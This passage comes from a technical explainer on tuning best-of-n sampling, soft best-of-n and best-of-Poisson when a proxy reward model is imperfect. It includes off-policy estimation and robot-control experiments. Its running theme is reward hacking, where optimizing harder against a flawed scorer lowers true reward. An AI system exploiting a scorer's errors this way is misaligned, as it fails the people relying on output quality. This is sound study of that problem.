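| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,407 |

Small errors in the fit produce large errors in n. If the ratio is 1.5, a 10% error in either direction moves the recommended n to 16 or 40. But if the parabola is right, this error loses only 1% of the achievable gain, because the curve is flat near its top.

The greater danger is that the parabola is wrong outside the measured range. Suppose someone measures the running example at n = 1, 2 and 4, where true reward is 0.475, 0.618 and 0.705. Fitting the two gains gives a = 0.368 and b = 0.101, which predicts a peak true reward of 0.81 at n = 76. The actual true reward there is 0.24, about half that of a single random answer. The first few candidates come mostly from the part of the ranking that the scorer gets right, so they provide little information about the top 5%.

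Adding a measurement past the peak fixes most of this. A fit to n = 1, 4 and 16 puts the peak between 4 and 5, and either n = 4 or n = 5 gives a true reward above 0.70. The parabola describes the running example no better than before, but the peak now lies between measured values of n, so the estimate only requires interpolation.

The formula can also predict a decline that never happens, because the parabola eventually turns down whenever b is positive. For a perfect scorer, with true reward n/(n+1), a fit to n = 1, 4 and 64 predicts a peak at about n = 309, although true reward never stops rising. A fitted peak beyond the largest measured n is therefore a reason to measure true reward at the peak before relying on it.

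### Logs with one label per prompt

All the methods so far use labels for many answers to the same prompt. A deployed system usually returns only one answer, which the user may rate. Schweisthal and colleagues give the example of a car manufacturer that wants to use customer feedback to improve an in-car assistant built on another company's model. Customers have not rated the answers that best-of-n would have chosen, so its performance has to be estimated from the records of the policy that was deployed. This is called off-policy evaluation.

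The standard techniques weight each logged answer by how much more often the new policy would return it than the old one did. This normally requires the model's probability for every complete answer, which many commercial providers do not supply. Schweisthal and colleagues avoid needing these probabilities by ranking answers by proxy score. Best-of-n returns an answer at proxy quantile u n u^(n−1) times as often as the reference model does, ignoring ties. Drawing extra answers to the same prompt and counting how many score lower is enough to estimate u.

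Their estimator takes four inputs:

- a log of prompts, each with one answer drawn from the reference model and its true reward;
- the scorer that best-of-n will use;
- a pool of extra unlabeled answers to each prompt, containing at least n − 1;
- a predictor that guesses the true reward of any answer.

Neither the scorer nor the predictor may have trained on the log. For each prompt, the estimator first computes the average predicted reward of the best-of-n winner over all subsets of size n, with the same subset weights as before. It then adds a correction:

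weight × (observed true reward − predicted true reward).

Suppose a logged answer outscored 90% of the extra answers. At n = 16, its weight is 16 × 0.9^15, or 3.29. If the predictor gave it 0.7 and the user found it wrong, the correction for that prompt is −2.31. An answer in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.0005, so it barely changes the estimate.

The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the predictor is bad. The weighted errors, averaged over the logged answers, equal the predictor's average error on the answers that best-of-n would return, with the sign reversed, so adding them cancels that error. Such methods are called doubly robust because they generally still work when either the weights or the predictor is wrong. Here the weights are correct on average by construction, so a poor predictor only makes the estimate noisier.

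Schweisthal and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any sufficient pool size, and that its confidence intervals become valid as the number of logged prompts grows. If the predictor also converges to the true reward and the pool keeps growing, no estimator of this kind can have a smaller variance in the limit. They assume in the proofs that each logged answer was a single draw. For a log from a system that already used best-of-4, the weight would be (n/4) u^(n−4), but they don't analyze that case.

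One rule for choosing n takes the count with the highest estimated true reward. Another, Safe Improvement, computes lower confidence bounds on the gain over n = 1 for all candidate counts together and picks the count with the highest bound. If no bound is positive, it keeps n = 1. The bounds are computed together because picking the highest of several noisy estimates favors those that are too high by chance. With many prompts and 95% bounds, the chosen count should do worse than n = 1 at most about 5% of the time.

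In a simulation with 4,096 logged answers and a scorer that overrated rare bad answers, the predictor alone was off by 0.369 at n = 256 and its 95% intervals never contained the true value. The doubly robust estimate was off by 0.003 on average, and its intervals contained the true value 94% of the time.

In the harder GSM8K experiments, Schweisthal and colleagues stored 512 answers to each of 3,973 problems, revealed one label per problem, and considered sample counts in powers of two from 1 to 256. They used three answering models and two scorers, OASST-RM-2.1 and the more accurate Skywork-Reward-V2. The table shows the average change in test accuracy, in percentage points, compared with n = 1.

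| Scorer and answering model | Always n = 256 | Predictor alone | Doubly robust, highest estimate | Doubly robust, Safe Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +4.84 | +4.51 | +3.98 |
| OASST, Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +0.33 | −0.09 | −0.05 |
| OASST, Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | −0.28 | −0.82 | −0.19 |
| Skywork, Gemma-2-2B | +23.71 | +23.71 | +22.91 | +20.57 |
| Skywork, Llama-3.2-3B | +15.92 | +15.92 | +15.07 | +14.12 |
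| Skywork, Qwen3.5-4B | +3.11 | +3.11 | +2.91 | +2.23 |

Safe Improvement reduced the losses with the weaker scorer but also reduced the gain with the better one. With the OASST scorer, it still chose a harmful count in 12% of repetitions for Llama and 14% for Qwen, well above the nominal 5%, again because there were too few labels among the highest-scoring samples. At n = 256, the 3,973 logged labels were worth about 25 equally weighted ones, too few for the large-sample theory to be accurate, and the 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 75% to 90% of the time. Allowing counts up to 512 roughly doubled the rate of harmful choices, to 24% for Llama and 33% for Qwen.

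Choosing n by the predictor alone beat the doubly robust estimator's highest-estimate rule in all six rows, and beat Safe Improvement in five. The predictor's accuracy estimates were biased, but by nearly the same amount at every n, so the bias hardly affected the choice. It also had the advantage that the team had fitted it to labeled answers from 3,500 other GSM8K problems. When they gave it larger errors in the simulation, it led to a harmful choice every time, while the doubly robust rules kept most of the available gain. The correction is most useful when there is plenty of logged feedback but no trustworthy way to predict true reward. With a good labeled set from the same kind of prompts, the simpler calibration may work better.

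### When wrong answers have a cost

Accuracy gives a wrong answer a value of 0, but a wrong answer can be worse than none. Let a correct answer be worth 1 and a wrong one −c. If best-of-n always returns an answer and is right with probability p, its expected value is (1 + c)p − c. This is highest where p is highest, so c doesn't change the best n. But it does affect whether to answer at all, because the expected value is positive only if p exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 80% when c = 4.

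The penalty for a wrong answer starts to affect n when the system can decline to answer. *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studied such a case, in which a model keeps writing programs until one passes a set of unit tests. Some faulty programs pass the tests, and resampling cannot remove these false positives. Weaker models produced more of them on the coding benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, so a weak enough model could not match a strong model's single-attempt accuracy even with unlimited resampling. When false positives also carried a penalty, the best number of attempts was finite and often very low.

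A simple mixture shows how this happens. On half the problems, each attempt has a 50% chance of being correct and faulty programs never pass. On the other half, the model never writes a correct program, but each attempt has a 5% chance of passing anyway. With up to n attempts, the average value is

0.5(1 − 0.5^n) − 0.5c(1 − 0.95^n).

When c = 0, the value keeps rising with n. When c = 1, it peaks at 0.376 at n = 4 and falls to 0.097 by n = 32. When c = 4, it peaks at n = 2. The model solves the easy problems within a few attempts, so further attempts go almost entirely to problems on which it can only produce false positives. Neither kind of problem has an interior peak by itself.

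The subset estimator extends to this case. If s of M labeled attempts at a problem pass the tests and t of those are correct, the estimated value of up to n attempts is

[t − c(s − t)]/s × [1 − C(M−s, n)/C(M, n)],

or 0 if none pass. Averaging this over problems and comparing values of n gives the best limit on attempts. A price per candidate can be subtracted in the same way. In the running example, the sixth candidate raises true reward by only 0.0027, so at any higher price per candidate the best n is below 6.

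## Soft best-of-n: sampling among the candidates instead of taking the top one

However well a user tunes n, best-of-n returns an overrated answer whenever one tops the pool. Soft best-of-n returns it only some of the time. It draws n answers from the reference model and scores them as before, then picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. If the scores are s_1 to s_n, it returns candidate i with probability

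exp(λ s_i) / [exp(λ s_1) + … + exp(λ s_n)].

The inverse temperature λ sets how strongly the scores affect which answer is chosen. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (Verdun, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method under this name, but its λ is the reciprocal of the one used here. For a pool of three answers with scores 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, the formula gives these probabilities.

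| λ | Answer scoring 0.2 | Answer scoring 0.6 | Answer scoring 0.9 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.567 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.178 | 0.798 | 0.830 |
| 50 | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | over 0.999 | 0.900 |

At λ = 0, every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the result is one ordinary draw from the reference model, whatever n is. As λ goes to infinity, the top candidate's probability goes to 1 and the method becomes best-of-n.

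Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but soft selection also uses the gaps between them. Scores of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 at λ = 5 give probabilities of 0.30, 0.33 and 0.37, which is close to a random pick. The right λ therefore depends on the reward model's units. If another model's scores are ten times as spread out, λ has to be a tenth as large to give the same probabilities. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this dependence by converting scores to quantiles first.

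Soft best-of-n can equivalently be implemented with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds independent Gumbel noise with a standard deviation of about 1.28/λ to each score and returns the candidate with the highest total. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives this equivalence as another motivation for the method. At λ = 20 the standard deviation is 0.064, so a lead of 0.01 hardly matters and a lead of 0.3 nearly always decides the choice.

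### More candidates at a fixed λ

With best-of-n, each extra candidate pushes the selected answer further up the proxy ranking. With soft selection at a fixed λ, this push fades if the scores are bounded. A candidate's chance of selection is its weight, exp(λ × score), divided by the pool's total weight. As the pool grows, the average weight per candidate settles at a fixed number, and the method returns each answer with a probability proportional to

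reference probability × exp(λ × score).

This distribution is the exponential tilt of the reference model. It gives the highest expected proxy reward of any distribution with the same KL divergence from the reference model. Computing it directly would mean summing over every answer the model could write, so soft best-of-n approximates it from samples.

In the running example, with the quantile u as the score, the tilt has density λ exp(λu)/(exp(λ) − 1), and its expected true reward is

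(19e^λ − 20e^(0.95λ) + 1) / [λ(e^λ − 1)].

| λ | Chance that the selected answer is in the top 5% | True reward with unlimited candidates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.475 |
| 2 | 11% | 0.601 |
| 5 | 22% | 0.691 |
| 7 | 30% | 0.702 |
| 10 | 39% | 0.687 |
| 20 | 63% | 0.582 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.347 |

A user who sets λ = 7 can draw as many candidates as the budget allows and still get about 0.70. But a large λ over-selects in the same way as a large n, so the user has to tune λ instead of n. Near the top of the ranking, the tilt's density is almost the same as that of best-of-n with n = λ, which is why λ = 50 gives 0.347 and best-of-50 gives 0.344.

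The tilt's highest true reward, 0.702, is also slightly below the 0.719 of best-of-6. The two have nearly the same distance from the reference model (0.95 and 0.96 nats) and nearly the same mean quantile (0.858 and 0.857), but the tilt puts more probability at both ends of the ranking. It puts 30% in the misleading top 5% and 2.9% in the bottom half, against 26% and 1.6% for best-of-6. The tilt is optimal for proxy reward but not for true reward, and Huang and colleagues show that even the exact tilt can fail badly when the average probability ratio C is small but the largest ratio is not.

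### How fast soft selection approaches the tilt

Verdun and colleagues measure the distance by the KL divergence of the tilt from soft best-of-n. They prove that it is at most

log(1 + V/n),

where V is the variance of exp(λ × score) over the reference model's answers, divided by the square of its mean. The candidates must be independent draws. For scores between 0 and 1, V is at most sinh²(λ/2), so the divergence is at most sinh²(λ/2)/n. Either way the bound shrinks like 1/n.

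At λ = 7 with quantile scores, V is 2.5, and 250 candidates bring the bound down to 0.01 nats. The version of the bound that assumes only that scores lie between 0 and 1 would require about 27,000, because it has to cover a model in which one answer in 1,100 scores 1 and all the others score 0. The tilted distribution would return that rare answer half the time, but a pool of 250 usually wouldn't contain it.

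For a pool of n candidates, the same result guarantees a divergence of at most δ as long as λ is no larger than log(1 + 4nδ). For δ = 0.1, λ can be as large as 3.7 with 100 candidates and 8.3 with 10,000. Above this limit the theorem gives no useful guarantee, so it gives none for best-of-n, where λ is infinite. Verdun and colleagues illustrate the difference using a model with three possible outputs, which have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 and increasing rewards. Best-of-n stayed visibly off the optimal curve of reward against KL divergence until n was about 50, while soft selection could follow the curve closely.

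A further theorem shows that, for proxy scores between 0 and 1, soft selection's expected score falls below the tilt's by a fraction of at most M/(M + n), where M = exp(λ) / (average of exp(λ × score)) − 1. With quantile scores and λ = 7, M is about 6, so with 50 candidates the expected score is at most 11% below the tilt's.

Verdun and colleagues also state that the 1/n rate for the divergence cannot be improved, but this seems to be wrong. In an example with two equally likely answers scored 0 and 1, setting λ = log 3 makes the tilt return the higher-scoring answer 75% of the time. Their formula gives a divergence of 0.025 here for n = 10. Direct calculation gives 0.0011, because soft best-of-10 returns the higher-scoring answer 73.0% of the time. At n = 100 the divergence is about 0.00001, about a hundredfold reduction for ten times as many candidates. The error is harmless for users,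 since the upper bound still holds and convergence is faster than the bound suggests.

### Bounds on drift and regret

Aminian and colleagues bound how far soft selection moves from the reference model. If scores lie between 0 and R, the KL divergence is at most

log( n / [1 + (n − 1) exp(−λR)] ).

This bound is 0 at λ = 0. For infinite λ it is log n, slightly looser than the standard best-of-n formula. For a finite λ it never exceeds λR, however many candidates the user draws, which quantifies the fading push described above. The bound is loose, though, since at λ = 7 and R = 1 it allows up to 7 nats, and the tilt in the running example has moved less than 1 nat.

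Their second result concerns regret against the ideal policy, which always gives an answer with the highest possible true reward. It assumes that true and proxy rewards both lie between 0 and R and that at least one answer has a proxy reward of exactly R. The regret of soft best-of-n is then at most

√E_λ (√C_proxy + √C_true) + 2R √(½ log(1 + (C_proxy − 1)/n)) + log(C_true)/λ.

C_true is 1 divided by the reference model's probability of producing an answer with the highest true reward, and C_proxy is the same for the highest proxy reward. E_λ measures the scorer's error as (1/λ) times the log of the average of exp(λ × squared gap between true and proxy reward). As λ approaches 0, E_λ approaches the mean squared error. As λ grows, the largest gaps count for more, and in the limit √E_λ is the largest gap over all possible answers.

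The middle term shrinks like 1/√n, but the first does not depend on n, so adding candidates cannot make up for a bad scorer. Raising λ makes the last term smaller and the first one larger. For best-of-n, the last term disappears and the first contains the largest gap. Best-of-n therefore has the smaller bound when the scorer is perfect, but a moderate λ can have the smaller bound when the scorer is accurate on most answers and badly wrong on a few.

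That comparison is between two upper limits on regret, and a smaller upper limit does not prove smaller regret. The limits are also far above the actual regret. Suppose the scorer is perfect, rewards run from 0 to 1, and the best answer turns up once in 50 draws. With n = 50, the middle term alone is 1.17, although regret cannot exceed 1. The true regret of best-of-50 is at most 0.36, the chance that the pool misses the best answer. With an imperfect scorer, √E_λ would have to be below about 0.07 for the first term to be informative. Aminian and colleagues have identified the right trade-off, but a user could not choose λ from these formulas.

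They also ran an experiment in which OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, answered prompts from AttaQ, a set of questions meant to provoke harmful answers. A language model acting as judge supplied the true reward. With Beaver 7B, the weaker of two reward models, true reward declined at large n, and soft selection reduced the decline. They show the results only in graphs.

### Tuning λ with labels

Suppose the three answers in the small pool, from lowest score to highest, have true rewards of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4, so the top-scored answer is the second best. Choosing at random and always taking the top answer both give an expected true reward of 0.400. Sampling between these extremes gives 0.437 at λ = 3 and 0.431 at λ = 5.

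The best λ follows from a short derivation. Write p_i for the probability of selecting candidate i and s̄ for the expected score under those probabilities. Differentiating the selection formula gives

dp_i/dλ = p_i (s_i − s̄).

Raising λ therefore moves probability from candidates below the pool's current expected score to those above it. If candidate i has true reward r_i, the pool's expected true reward changes at the rate

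Σ r_i p_i (s_i − s̄),

which is the covariance of true reward and score within the pool, with each candidate weighted by its selection probability. In the small pool it is +0.027 at λ = 0, about zero at λ = 3 and −0.005 at λ = 5.

Averaging this covariance over pools gives the slope of expected true reward with respect to λ, and a finite λ above 0 can be optimal only where that average is zero. Khalaf and colleagues derive this condition in an appendix, and HedgeTune uses it to tune soft selection. Their main text instead uses the covariance over all selected answers together, which also includes differences between pools. With n = 1, for example, λ has no effect on which answer is selected, so the true slope is 0, but the overall covariance in the running example is 0.071.

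Here too, a point with zero slope can be a trough instead of a peak. Khalaf and colleagues acknowledge that their single-extremum theorem does not cover soft selection, and report that tuning it with simple density estimates was numerically unstable. In the large-n limit, however, if true reward has one peak along the ranking, expected true reward has at most one peak as λ varies, because exp(λu) satisfies the strong positivity condition in Karlin's theorem.

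A user can also skip root-finding and maximize true reward directly. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, collect several labeled answers to each of a small number of prompts, compute the average true reward that soft selection would obtain from those pools, and adjust the weights by gradient ascent. Their method handles several scores at once. With a single score, the gradient is the average within-pool covariance. Wang and colleagues point out that if the scorer is good enough, true reward keeps rising as λ grows and there is no finite optimum, so they add an optional penalty on large weights. The best λ can also be negative if the proxy ranks answers so badly that lower scores indicate better answers.

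### Comparisons at the same n

Small pools behave differently from the large-n limit. The next table gives numerical results for the running example at λ = 20, which is much too high for an unlimited pool.

| Candidates | Soft selection, λ = 20 | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.725 | 0.719 |
| 8 | 0.726 | 0.711 |
| 10 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| 50 | 0.622 | 0.344 |
| Unlimited | 0.582 | 0 |

Soft selection with 6 or 8 candidates slightly outperforms best-of-n at its peak. When λ is large, soft selection changes the choice only in pools where the top two scores nearly tie. With 6 candidates, 23% of these near-ties fall in the top 5% of the ranking, where true reward drops 19 times as steeply as it rises elsewhere, so always taking the higher of the two scores lowers true reward on average. But the improvement over best-of-6 is less than 0.01, and getting it requires tuning two parameters.

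At n = 50 the gap is far larger, which helps to explain the 10% gain over best-of-n that Khalaf and colleagues reported for n of about 50 and above. Their figure refers to a probability of improvement, so only the pattern is comparable with the running example. In that example, soft selection with 50 candidates and λ = 7 gets 0.705, about twice as much as best-of-50 but less than best-of-6. Most of its advantage at n = 50 comes from comparing it with best-of-n at a count well past best-of-n's peak.

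Results with trained proxies are consistent with this. Where true reward rose and then fell under best-of-n, soft selection with a well-chosen λ reached the same maximum and then stayed nearly flat as n increased. Soft selection therefore protects against drawing too many candidates, which is useful when other constraints fix n. In the running example, λ also does not need precise tuning, since any value from 5 to 10 keeps the large-n true reward within 0.015 of its maximum.

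### A test on robot control

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a test outside text generation in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. They used the model π0.5 on 60 simulated cases in which a robot arm had to complete a task without violating safety constraints, such as avoiding a person's hand.

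At each decision, the model proposed 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the next five control steps for each sequence and scored them, weighting safety and progress equally. The robot executed the selected sequence, then the process repeated. The team introduced one of three errors into the scoring simulator: random noise of 100 mm in predicted object positions, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, or an arm that responded too strongly. The simulator that carried out the actions stayed accurate.

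They set λ to 0.5, 2, 8 and 16 times the typical spread of scores within a pool, so that the settings would be comparable across errors. Without steering (one proposal per decision), the robot completed 43.8% of episodes safely and violated a constraint in 10.3%. The table compares best-of-75 with the soft setting the team highlights for each error.

| Error in the scoring simulator | Best-of-75: safe completion | Violations | Soft setting | Safe completion | Violations |
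|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% | 16 | 53.0% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% | 8 | 52.2% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% | 2 | 45.8% | 8.2% |

Soft selection raised safe completion over no steering by 8 to 9 percentage points for the two arm errors, but by only 2 with noisy positions. Setting λ to 0.5 lost most of the benefit under the arm errors. No λ was best on both measures for every type of error, so a developer who does not know how the scorer is wrong could not have picked the right one in advance.

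The advantage over best-of-75 is less certain than the advantage over no steering. Each percentage comes from 600 episodes, so if the episodes are independent, the difference between two percentages has a standard error of nearly 3 points. The gains of 4.3 and 4.4 points over best-of-75 are about one and a half times that, and choosing the best of several settings after seeing the results inflates them somewhat. Soft selection with the weakly responding arm also completed more episodes safely than best-of-75 with an accurate scoring simulator, which completed 49.8%. That could be chance, or the scoring rule could explain it, because even an accurate prediction covers only the next five steps.

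These comparisons also hold the pool at 75 candidates. In one group of tasks near a person, with the strongly responding arm, drawing fewer candidates worked better than softening the choice among many. Best-of-n completed 82% of episodes safely with 30 candidates and 70% with 75, while soft selection from 75, at a setting of 16, completed 68%. Soft selection reduced violations to 12%, from 18% for best-of-75, but best-of-30 had only 10%. Khattar and colleagues picked this group because it showed a clear decline, and each figure rests on only 50 episodes.

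## Drawing the sample count from a Poisson distribution

Soft selection approaches the exponential tilt only as the pool grows, and the user has to set both n and λ. Khalaf and colleagues propose best-of-Poisson, which has one setting and gets close to the tilt with a handful of candidates. Like best-of-n, it always returns the top-scored candidate, but it draws a new sample count for every request.

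1. Choose a rate μ above 0.
2. Draw a whole number n' from the Poisson distribution with mean μ, which gives the value k with probability e^(−μ) μ^k / k!.
3. Draw n = n' + 1 answers from the reference model.
4. Score them and return the one with the highest proxy reward.

The average count is μ + 1. At μ = 5 that is 6, and 74% of requests use between 4 and 8 candidates. The extra 1 guarantees an answer to return. Khalaf and colleagues leave it out of their NeurIPS slides, and a user who followed the slides literally at μ = 5 would have no candidates for 0.7% of requests.

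### The distribution of the selected answer

The selected answer lies below proxy quantile u if the guaranteed candidate and all n' others do. The guaranteed candidate does so with probability u. The others do so with probability u^n', and averaging this over the Poisson distribution gives

Σ e^(−μ) (μu)^k / k! = e^(−μ(1−u)).

Multiplying the two gives the distribution function u e^(−μ(1−u)), and differentiating gives the density:

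(1 + μu) e^(μ(u−1)), with mean 1 − 1/μ + (1 − e^(−μ))/μ².

As μ approaches 0, the density becomes flat and the method returns one ordinary answer. For larger μ, the dominant factor is e^(μu), which has the same form as the factor in the exponential tilt. The other factor, 1 + μu, strengthens the selection slightly, so μ = 5 corresponds to a tilt with λ = 6.16.

The KL divergence from the reference model is

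log(μ + 1) − 1 + e^(−(μ+1)) [Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)]/μ,

where Ei is the exponential integral, a standard function in numerical software. The next table compares three methods at the same mean quantile. The non-integer n comes from the best-of-n formulas and is only for comparison, since nobody can draw 5.24 answers. The last two columns use the running example's true reward.

| Method | Mean quantile | KL divergence (nats) | Chance of the top 5% | True reward |
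|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt, λ = 6.16 | 0.840 | 0.8329 | 26.6% | 0.700 |
| Best-of-Poisson, μ = 5 | 0.840 | 0.8334 | 26.0% | 0.703 |
| Best-of-n, n = 5.24 | 0.840 | 0.8471 | 23.6% | 0.718 |

Best-of-Poisson is much closer to the tilt than best-of-n is, but best-of-n is already close. The divergence of best-of-n is at most about 0.024 nats higher than that of a tilt with the same mean quantile.

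In their preprint, Khalaf and colleagues computed the excess for best-of-Poisson numerically and reported that it is at most 0.007 nats. Their formula gives a maximum of about 0.0007, near μ = 3.5, so the reported limit is correct but about ten times higher than necessary. An online summary of their conference paper gives a limit of 0.0008, which agrees with the formula.

### An exact version

A small change to the algorithm removes even this gap. Instead of adding 1 to n', draw n itself from the Poisson distribution and draw again whenever it comes out as 0. The same sum, without the k = 0 term, gives the distribution function

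(e^(μu) − 1)/(e^μ − 1),

whose density is μ e^(μu)/(e^μ − 1). This is exactly the exponential tilt of the quantile with λ = μ. Reproducing the tilt in the table's first row takes 6.17 candidates on average, against 6 for best-of-Poisson in the second row.

The slides call the tilt "unrealizable in practice" because its normalizing constant is a sum over every answer the model could write. That is true for a tilt by raw scores. For a tilt by quantiles, the constant is (e^λ − 1)/λ, and the user doesn't need to compute it or estimate any quantiles, only to draw a random number of candidates and keep the best one.

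### Finer control over drift

Another reason for randomizing, given in the slides, is that best-of-n controls KL divergence only coarsely. Going from 1 candidate to 2 raises the divergence from 0 to 0.193 nats, with nothing in between. If a developer allows at most 0.12 nats, the only fixed count that qualifies is n = 1, where the mean quantile is 0.5. Best-of-Poisson with μ = 1 has a KL divergence of 0.107 nats and reaches a mean quantile of 0.632.

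A simpler randomization does almost as well, though. Drawing a second candidate for 79% of requests gives the same mean quantile at 0.113 nats. Any mixture of two neighboring counts gives continuous control, so the Poisson distribution's only advantage is that it saves a few thousandths of a nat.

### What closeness to the tilt guarantees

In their conference abstract, Khalaf and colleagues call best-of-Poisson a "near-exact approximation" of the policy with the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Here, reward means the proxy reward, which their analysis assumes is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over the reference model's answers. Converting scores to quantiles satisfies this assumption but changes the quantity being optimized.

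With raw scores, the approximation can be much worse. If the scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-Poisson at μ = 9 raises the average score by 1.51 and uses 1.315 nats. A tilt by the raw scores achieves the same increase with 1.138 nats, because it can favor an answer that scores far above the others, while best-of-Poisson uses only the order. The excess of 0.177 nats is over 200 times the maximum for quantiles. Khalaf and colleagues describe their method as an inference-time approximation to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Such training normally optimizes raw scores, so their description depends heavily on the conversion to quantiles.

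The divergence figures can also be too high for a model with few possible answers, as Beirami and colleagues showed for the best-of-n formula.

Drawing the sample count from a Poisson distribution does not prevent true reward from eventually declining. As μ grows, the density concentrates at the top of the proxy ranking and expected true reward approaches r(1), as it does for best-of-n.

### Why it cannot beat the best fixed count

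In the running example, the expected true reward of best-of-Poisson is

[19(μ − 1) − (19μ − 20) e^(−μ/20) − e^(−μ)] / μ².

| μ | Average number of candidates | Best-of-Poisson | Best-of-n with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.583 | 0.618 |
| 5 | 6 | 0.703 | 0.719 |
| 10 | 11 | 0.679 | 0.683 |
| 20 | 21 | 0.571 | 0.570 |
| 49 | 50 | 0.347 | 0.344 |

True reward peaks at 0.705 near μ = 5.7, below the 0.719 that best-of-6 reaches. Once μ is slightly above 30, the method does worse than returning one random answer.

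For any scorer and true reward, not just those in this example, no μ can give a higher expected true reward than the best fixed count. Each request is an ordinary best-of-n request with a randomly chosen n, so expected true reward is a weighted average of f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on, and an average cannot exceed the largest value in it. The same argument holds for averages over many prompts. It also applies to the exact version, which is why the tilt's highest true reward in the running example is only 0.702.

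At μ = 5.7, about 8% of requests use three candidates or fewer, and about 6% use eleven or more. The small pools often contain no very good answer. About 45% of the large pools contain an answer from the misleading top 5%, compared with 26% of pools of six. A fixed count of six avoids both extremes.

This spread also brings the method close to the tilt, which leaves more probability at both ends of the ranking than best-of-n does. In the running example, true reward collapses at the top end, so in the table of three methods at the same mean quantile, true reward is lower for methods closer to the tilt. If the scorer's highest-ranked answers really were much better than the rest, the order could reverse, but the best fixed count would still be at least as good as the best μ.

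Randomizing the count can help when the average is too high. Well past the peak, f(n) falls less and less steeply, so the requests with fewer candidates gain more than those with extra candidates lose. The net gain is 0.003 at an average of 50 candidates, much too small to make up for a badly chosen average.

### Tuning μ

A calibration set can be used to tune μ in the same way as n. The condition that Khalaf and colleagues derive for the best μ is that the average of

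r(u) × [u − 1 + u/(1 + μu)]

over the selected answer's quantile must equal 0. The expression in brackets is the derivative of the log density with respect to μ. At μ = 5.7 it is negative for quantiles below 0.854 and positive above. Good answers below that point therefore favor a smaller μ, and good answers above it favor a larger one. HedgeTune solves this condition as it does for best-of-n, except that μ needs no rounding.

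An equivalent condition is easier to interpret. For a Poisson distribution, the slope of expected true reward with respect to μ equals the average of f(n + 1) − f(n) over the counts drawn. At the best μ this average is zero, because the gain from adding a candidate to requests with small pools cancels the loss from adding one to requests with large pools. As μ approaches 0 the slope becomes f(2) − f(1), so a user can check whether a small μ helps by testing whether true reward and proxy quantile are positively correlated.

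Choosing μ again requires no root-finding. The subset estimates of f(n) already give the true reward at each count, and averaging them with the Poisson probabilities as weights estimates the true reward for any μ. The labeled pool only has to be larger than almost every count the method will draw. At μ = 5.7, a pool of 20 covers all but a few requests in a million, but a pool that small gives noisy estimates. In the running example, μ doesn't have to be precise, because any value from 4 to 8 gives a true reward of at least 0.695.

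Khalaf and colleagues also apply their single-extremum theorem to best-of-Poisson, but the earlier counterexample has two turning points here too. With that scorer, true reward peaks at about 0.87 with μ near 15, falls to 0.54 near μ = 2,700 and rises to 0.59 by μ = 100,000. If f(n) has only one peak, however, true reward under best-of-Poisson has at most one. This follows from Karlin's theorem, because Poisson probabilities satisfy its positivity condition.

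### The published curves

Khalaf and colleagues compare the methods in three settings that they also used to test best-of-n and soft selection. On the curve where true reward is proportional to u^12 (1 − u), they tried 800 values of μ between 0 and 300 and found that HedgeTune recovered the true peak. With true reward scaled so that its highest possible value is 1, their formulas give a peak of 0.679 for best-of-n and about 0.667 for best-of-Poisson, so randomizing the count again lowers the peak true reward slightly.

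With the 60,000 summaries and an artificially reversed top slice, proxy reward kept rising for both methods as the average number of candidates increased, while true reward rose and then fell. The fixed counts went up to 1,000 but the Poisson rates only up to 50, so the best-of-Poisson results cover only the early part of the range.

The trained proxies on AlpacaFarm prompts showed the same pattern. In runs where true reward declined, both methods had a peak that tuning could find and lost true reward beyond it. Unlike soft selection, best-of-Poisson cannot hold its peak value as the average count grows, because μ sets both the amount of computation and the strength of selection.

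These experiments support tuning μ, but they give no reason to prefer best-of-Poisson to a tuned best-of-n if true reward is the only concern. If one of the curves showed a higher peak for best-of-Poisson, the cause would have to be sampling noise or a grid that skipped the best fixed count.

### Cost per request

With the best μ for the running example, best-of-Poisson draws an average of 6.7 candidates per request, 12% more than best-of-6. The count has a standard deviation of √μ, about 2.4 here, and the method draws 13 or more candidates for 1.4% of requests.

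The variation in sample count averages out over many requests, so a busy service can plan for it easily. Over 1,000 requests at μ = 5.7, the total is about 6,700 candidates with a standard deviation of 75, or roughly 1%. Individual response times are harder to predict. If the candidates run one after another, a request with 13 candidates takes about twice as long as the average one. If they run in parallel, the server needs spare capacity for the largest pools or has to make some candidates wait.

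Quality also varies from one request to the next. At μ = 5.7, about 1 request in 300 gets only one sample, which leaves the scorer no alternative to select. At μ = 1 the share is 37%, which may be unacceptable if the scorer is meant to filter out harmful answers. A developer could set a minimum count, but that would move the output further from the tilt.

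## Chi-squared regularization by rejection sampling

Best-of-n, soft selection and best-of-Poisson can all frequently return an answer that the reference model almost never writes. Huang and colleagues built a selection rule on pessimism, a principle from offline reinforcement learning that a high score should be trusted less when there is little evidence to support it. Here the evidence is the reference model's answers, because a reward model has usually been trained and checked on answers like those.

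### Why rare answers are dangerous

Suppose one answer in 10,000 scores 1 but has a true reward of 0, and every other score is right. The reward-model error ε is then only 0.01, but a policy that returns this answer half the time has a proxy reward 0.5 higher than its true reward.

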